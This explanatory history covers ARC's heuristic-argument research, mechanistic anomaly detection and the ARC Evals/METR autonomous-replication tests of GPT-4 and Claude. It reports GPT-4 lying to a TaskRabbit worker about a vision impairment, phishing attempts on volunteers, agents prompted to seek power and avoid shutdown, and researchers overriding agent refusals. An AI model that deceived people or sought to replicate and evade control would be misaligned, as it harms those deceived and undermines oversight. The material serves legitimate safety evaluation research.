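The paper's appendix proposes two uses for heuristic arguments in AI. One is estimating the probability of rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in a trillion uses, a million test runs will almost certainly miss it. A heuristic estimator would work from the model's structure instead. Random sampling would need about 2²⁵⁶ samples to tell a circuit that outputs 1 with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one that does so with probability 2⁻⁵¹², but multiplying estimates along the circuit can sometimes distinguish them quickly. The result would still be a best guess, and it could be badly wrong if the network contained a connection that nobody had noticed.

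The other use is distinguishing between different causes of the same output. ARC developed this idea in posts in November and December 2022 under the name *mechanistic anomaly detection*. In the diamond example, developers would collect cases where they are confident that the diamond is safe, and look for a heuristic argument that explains why the predictor's forecasts show the diamond there. If the frames of a forecast were unrelated, the diamond would be very unlikely to appear in every one. A good argument might explain why it does by pointing to something inside the predictor, such as a record of the diamond's position that carries over from one frame to the next.

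When the AI proposes a new plan, the developers check whether the same argument accounts for the diamond in the new forecast. If the plan would feed the camera a recording, the frames would agree because of the recording. The old argument doesn't cover that cause, so the detector flags the plan.

This avoids the hardest part of building a reporter, because nobody has to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones. But developers learn only that the cause is new. A guard who takes the diamond out, cleans it and puts it back might set off the detector too. The explanation also has to be narrow enough to exclude tampering. If it amounts to "either the diamond is there or something is fooling the camera", the detector won't flag tampering.

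Both uses require a way to find explanations inside a large trained network, and in 2022 ARC didn't yet have a satisfactory definition of a valid explanation.

### Do statistics and logic belong together?

One of the most detailed criticisms comes from someone who spent about three months at ARC trying to understand the program. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* (2025), apparently by the mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob, describes ARC as trying to merge statistics, which describes how quantities vary together, with logic, which derives statements from other statements. He left convinced that the two don't combine, and thought a single formalism for both was a mistake.

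He agreed that the presumption of independence often works in number theory, and that its failures often have simple reasons. A quarter of all numbers are divisible by 4 and a sixth by 6, but a twelfth are divisible by both, rather than the 1/24 that independence would predict. This is because both kinds of number are even, and among even numbers the two properties are independent. But such successes might show only that simple models tend to make good guesses. He compared ARC's hope to expecting a theory that unites chemistry with information theory because DNA interests people in both fields. Some failures are also harder to explain. For certain elliptic curves, a type of equation, simple heuristics keep underestimating the number of solutions until one understands some sophisticated structure.

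He withdrew the central objection after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The *no-coincidence principle* changed his mind. It holds that when something very surprising is true of a program, the program's code contains a reason for it. For example, a circuit with many input bits and five output bits might never output five zeros. A random function with that many inputs would almost certainly output five zeros for some input, so the circuit's behavior needs an explanation. Its last output bit might always be 1, or each output bit might depend on only a few input bits, so that the pattern isn't very unlikely. The second explanation is statistical. But another circuit might always output 0 because it searches for exceptions to a theorem, and a full explanation would then need a proof of the theorem. Finding all the reasons for surprising behavior therefore requires both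 statistical explanations and proofs.

This is a good reply to the claim that the two can't meet, but it depends on the principle, at least in some limited form. An unlimited version would conflict with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which some true statements have no proof in a given system. Cryptography is a more practical problem, since it can hide the reason for a program's behavior from anyone without a secret key. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* therefore still expresses doubt that ARC's methods will help much against well-hidden deception such as steganography, which hides messages in ordinary text. That would also limit mechanistic anomaly detection, because a detector can't compare causes it can't find. The essay adds that the twin prime example is largely a distraction, and that ARC's results were not yet exciting enough to show that the field would be productive.

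ARC has looked for settings simple enough to prove a version of the principle. One involves counting triangles in graphs, which are networks of points and lines. As Hilton describes it, a graph with a sufficiently unusual number of triangles always has a short explanation that a fast program can check, while a random graph almost never has one. Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended this to larger polygons and to the permanent, a quantity computed from a grid of numbers. The principle held in these cases, but ARC concluded that neither was rich enough to be interesting.

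### From judging arguments to beating samples

In *Research update*, ARC returned to the question, still open from 2022, of whether an efficient heuristic estimator exists, and looked for a version of the law of iterated expectations. Roughly, this law would mean that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict which way further arguments will move its estimate, because the estimate should already include any predictable change.

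Christiano spent part of this period in government. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* lists him as head of AI safety at the U.S. AI Safety Institute, where his job was to design and run tests of advanced models for capabilities that matter to national security.

Neyman wrote on ARC's site that conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest he had seen since his internship in 2022. Much of the recent research is about *mechanistic estimation*, which means predicting a system's average behavior by analyzing its structure. The aim is to do at least as well as sampling, which is hard to match because it works on almost anything, although halving its error takes four times as many samples. ARC has found fairly general methods for problems that come down to averaging a product of random quantities. The program now has a clearer test than it had in 2022, because researchers can compare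 an estimate with what sampling achieves for the same amount of computing instead of asking whether an argument looks valid. This approach also fits the advice in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* to study particular systems and worry less about universal questions of logic.

Christiano returned as executive director in August 2026, and Hilton stayed on as vice president of research. Christiano still advises the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, one day a week. The OpenAI Foundation has also appointed him to its safety and security committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI.

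Christiano's plan is to explain why a network behaves as it does in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and then train against any bad behavior it predicts. Nobody can do this for current models. For example, researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of math problem, but they can't work out the rate by analyzing the network. Christiano thinks it very likely that such explanations exist, but he gives less than a 50% chance that finding one is not much harder than training the network.

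Overall, Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. In 2022 Xu gave a much higher chance, one in three, of solving ELK, but the two estimates concern different goals and only the newer one has a deadline. Christiano regards the work as a backup in case existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, which he considers 20 to 30 percent likely. He also concedes one of the main arguments against the work, that existing methods may be good enough in principle but fail because developers apply them badly, a problem a new theory would do little to fix. If ARC's approach is wrong, he sees a significant chance that it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

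## ARC Evals and the first tests of frontier models

Beth Barnes, who shared an ELK prize with Nate Thomas, came to ARC from OpenAI in 2022 to start a group that tested models companies had already built. She reported to Christiano and also took advice from Karnofsky. The project, which became known as ARC Evals, ran mostly apart from the work of ARC's theorists, who were looking for methods that would work on any future model.

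Barnes wanted companies to make commitments before their models became dangerous. For example, a company could promise that once a model reached a certain level of ability, the company would not train a larger one until it had met a set standard of alignment. To keep that promise, it would need a *dangerous capability evaluation*, a test of whether a model could do something that would make it a serious risk.

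In July, *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)* (Barnes, 2022) advertised for 3 to 10 testers at $50 an hour, to join Barnes's three or four contractors and interns. The testers would simulate the outside world, as in a text-based game, while a model tried to make money and copy itself. They would also look for steps that a model would have to take to gain power but that current models seemed unable to take. They would then try to disprove each finding by looking for a way around the step or a prompt that got the model through it.

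Barnes was still looking for people on 9 September. One person who offered to work full-time without pay joined briefly, but said they had been too distracted by the larger implications to be much use. Barnes was also hiring a researcher and a web developer, and warned applicants that the plans would probably change a lot and that she had been a manager for only a few months.

### Why test for replication?

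*Autonomous replication* is a model's ability to acquire resources, run copies of itself and keep going without human help. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a 2023 interview, Barnes said she had made it the threshold because it removes a limit on the damage a technology can do. When most technologies go wrong, the damage tends to limit itself because a person has to decide when to use them, but this doesn't apply to a model that seeks power and runs without anyone's involvement.

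A model that can't survive and spread unaided can't yet cause a catastrophe this way. ARC Evals called this a "safety argument", meaning a simple, testable case that a model is unlikely to be catastrophic. Once a model can replicate, its developer needs a different argument, such as that strong security keeps the model confined or that the model is reliably aligned.

ARC's threshold assumes that nobody tries to stop the model. The test is therefore cautious, since a model could pass it and still fail in a world where people notice runaway programs and shut them down. But a model could be dangerous without being able to replicate. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, the slides for a talk by Barnes, Barnes and Chan (2023) conceded that the test would miss a model that gave people dangerous scientific help or persuaded them on a very large scale. They still preferred it because most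 other disasters they could imagine required the same core skills, such as planning far ahead, understanding one's situation and getting things done on a computer.

Cheaper tests were available, such as giving a participant $100 and having the model try to talk them into handing it over. That test is easy to run and could produce a score, but it isn't clear what score would indicate danger. Replication tests need people to simulate the world and judge the results, which makes them expensive and somewhat subjective. Barnes and Chan thought the expense was reasonable, arguing that a company that spends more than $100 million on training a model can spend over 1 percent of that on finding out whether the model is dangerous.

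### Turning a text generator into an agent

A language model only produces text, so ARC connected it to a *scaffolding* program that turned the text into actions. In the prompt, ARC told the model that it was running on a cloud server and listed commands that let it run code, browse the web, reason in writing or give a task to a new copy of itself. ARC also gave it the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down. After each command, the scaffolding added the result to the prompt and the model chose its next step.

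Early models handled this badly. In one task, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had to modify its own scaffolding to see how much more text it had room for. It assigned a copy of itself to find the right part of the code. The copy searched for a phrase and found no matches, then wrote that the matches looked good and that it should summarize what it had found. Barnes and Chan also list cases in which the model broke the code without checking it, or shut down the old program before starting the new one. They still thought the model had the basic idea, and were struck by how far models had come in a few years.

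ARC developed this method in 2022. Its job advertisements from that year describe a working interface and tests on text-davinci-002, an earlier OpenAI model. The tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude are harder to date. OpenAI and ARC published the results in March 2023, and one person who defended the tests online wrote that ARC ran them when GPT-4 was due for release within weeks. If so, at least some of ARC's best-known testing took place in early 2023.

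### GPT-4 and Claude

OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions of GPT-4, but not to the one it released. ARC could not fine-tune the models, meaning train them further for the tasks.

ARC first asked the model to write plans for making money or copying itself to new servers, and judged whether the plans could work. It then tested whether the model could carry out the individual steps. For example, GPT-4 had to rent and set up a server, install an open-source language model on it, hide its traces and run a phishing attack to trick someone into giving away a password.

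A researcher supervised every step and did some of the work. ARC had no good way to connect GPT-4 to the internet, so a person operated the browser, making the clicks the model specified and describing each page to it. The phishing targets were volunteers or ARC employees. When a step would have been illegal or dangerous, researchers sometimes told the model that it had succeeded, to see whether it could continue sensibly.

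The team also gave GPT-4 help that a model on its own would not have. Sometimes GPT-4 suggested several actions and a person picked the best one, or a person corrected facts it had made up. Barnes described some of this as a substitute for fine-tuning. The team looked for mistakes that more training could probably remove and fixed them by hand, to see whether a deeper problem remained. Failure despite this help was better evidence that the model was not dangerous.

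GPT-4 understood the setup quickly. This impressed Barnes more after she tried to explain the same arrangement of servers and programs to people and found how confusing it was. But the model applied its knowledge poorly. Its phishing plans read like a blog post warning potential victims, and it would get to the email with the link before it had built the website the link was supposed to open.

OpenAI reported that the versions of GPT-4 ARC tested were ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. ARC reached a similar conclusion about Claude. OpenAI cautioned that its results might not hold for the GPT-4 released to the public, which could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems. Limits in both areas had held the earlier versions back. OpenAI said that ARC would have to test the released model, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could make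 a reliable judgment.

### The TaskRabbit worker

One exchange became much better known than the overall result. One of ARC's tasks was to use services such as TaskRabbit, where people do odd jobs for pay. GPT-4 messaged a TaskRabbit worker to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot that couldn't solve the puzzle. GPT-4, which ARC had prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

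GPT-4 had access to the internet only through an ARC researcher, who acted as its browser, pasted its messages into the chat and was ready to take over if the model wrote something that might upset the worker. The worker knew none of this. ARC had set the task and a person delivered the lie, but according to OpenAI's account, the model came up with it. This is decent evidence that GPT-4 could invent a lie when the truth would have hindered its task, but it says little about whether the model could replicate. The team later said that the story had received more attention than they expected.

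### Twelve tasks

Later that year, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) published a fuller study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They built four agents and gave each the same twelve tasks. Two agents used the released GPT-4, one with very simple scaffolding and one that could also delegate to copies of itself. The other two could delegate as well, but one ran on an early version of GPT-4 and the other on Claude.

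The twelve tasks ranged from finding a password on a computer, the easiest, to carrying out a complete phishing attack, one of the hardest. Others were to create a Bitcoin wallet, count the dogs in a picture and install a language model on a rented server. All were meant to be easier than replicating in the real world. An agent that could replicate should manage most or all of them, so failing many is evidence that an agent can't replicate.

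The agents received much less help than GPT-4 had in the earlier tests. Researchers stepped in mainly to simulate risky actions, work around faults in their own tools and override refusals. When an agent wrote that it could not complete a task, a researcher changed the sentence to say that the agent would make a plan, and it usually carried on. Kinniment and colleagues did this to measure what the agents could do, whether or not they were willing.

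The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made plausible plans and got many steps right, but then ran into a problem they could not solve. In the phishing task, a GPT-4 agent had to obtain the Harvard login of a student who had agreed to take part. Early in a run of more than a hundred actions, it researched a different person with the same name. It then wrote an invitation to a Harvard event tailored to that person's work.

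Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate themselves. They would not say the same of the next generation of models, which might use 100 times as much effective computing power, unless someone tested those models during training. In the same study, the released GPT-4 completed three more tasks than the early version, so ARC's March result, which came from tests of early versions, had probably understated what the public model could do.

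### Too little help, too little access, too much risk

Some readers thought the agents had failed because ARC had built weak ones. One of them gave the dog-counting task to ChatGPT with no scaffolding, passed back only the error messages, and got a script that gave reasonable results. The reader argued that a safety test should determine whether any agent could ever do the task in a reasonable number of tries.

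The team replied that it was demonstrating a method and that better agents were almost certainly possible. Each agent had tried each task once. The team also said that solving parts of a task is quite different from completing the whole task alone, because agents often came close and then failed on something very small.

The reader's question was the better one for judging danger. One agent's failure to replicate doesn't show that the model can't, and Kinniment and colleagues say that their results put no upper limit on the risk from a model. The earlier tests, in which people corrected mistakes by hand, came closer than the pilot study to measuring what a model might do with better tools, but they relied on the researchers' judgment about which mistakes were easy to fix. The pilot study was a cleaner measure of what an agent could do unaided.

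ARC also depended on the companies, since it could test only what they let it use. The team later said that it had worked under nondisclosure agreements and had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. When an Anthropic employee argued that no outside group could yet carry out a serious audit, the team's reply largely accepted the criticism but said that the companies' reluctance to share access and information limited audits more than the team's own capacity or expertise did. The team also wanted to correct the impression that it officially oversaw the AI companies and would alert the public if something alarming happened.

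The angriest objections were about the danger of the tests themselves. ARC had told a new model to seek power and put it in contact with the internet and an unsuspecting worker. One critic compared this to spraying a new strain of Ebola around an airport to see whether it would start a pandemic. Defenders answered that a researcher mediated every step of the model's contact with the outside world. They added that many people at OpenAI and other companies had already been using GPT-4 with much less caution, and that OpenAI was about to release it anyway. An ARC researcher wrote that the tests were much less likely than the release to lead to an AI takeover.

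That is a convincing defense of the GPT-4 tests, but it would not cover a model whose developer had tightly restricted access to it, or one able to fool the person supervising it. Barnes partly agreed, saying that ARC Evals might sometimes be the main group training models to behave badly and should then look for harmless stand-ins. For example, to find out whether safety training removes hidden deception, researchers could teach a model to make snide remarks in its private reasoning and check whether the training removes them. Her team was also setting up a safety oversight board, to which it would have to justify experiments before running them.

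### From ARC Evals to METR

In December 2023 the team left ARC and became an independent nonprofit called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR described the move as the end of an "incubation period". By then its main idea, that someone should test for autonomous replication, had spread. ARC Evals' job advertisement *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus* credits the team with getting people to take this idea for granted, and notes that AI companies had pledged to run such tests. An employer has reason to overstate its influence when recruiting, but the pledges do show that companies had taken up the idea.

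The models have changed far more than the idea behind the tests. METR's latest measurements test whether AI can speed up AI research, not whether it can replicate itself. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities were improving rapidly in public models and becoming harder to measure.

METR now also examines what models do inside the companies that build them. Barnes argued in 2023 that using a model internally could be almost as risky as releasing it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's current guidance covers questions such as whether a company's own agents could do serious harm without getting caught.

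METR's access to models has improved, though unevenly. In June 2026 it tested the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual safeguards (METR, 2026). ARC had access to neither kind of version when it tested GPT-4. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

Anthropic went further in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

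The first large report under this arrangement appeared three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase.

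Outsiders can't fully check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose where they depended on missing evidence. Readers therefore know much more than they did about ARC's work in 2022, but they have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points.

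OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" there too. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November with METR and three other organizations give narrower access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

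METR's part consists of two assessments, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes their terms. In one, METR will test the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its models. In the other, it will search OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, for misbehavior the company's own tests may have missed. METR can sample versions of the model from different stages of the run and choose what to look for, but the agreement covers only that run.
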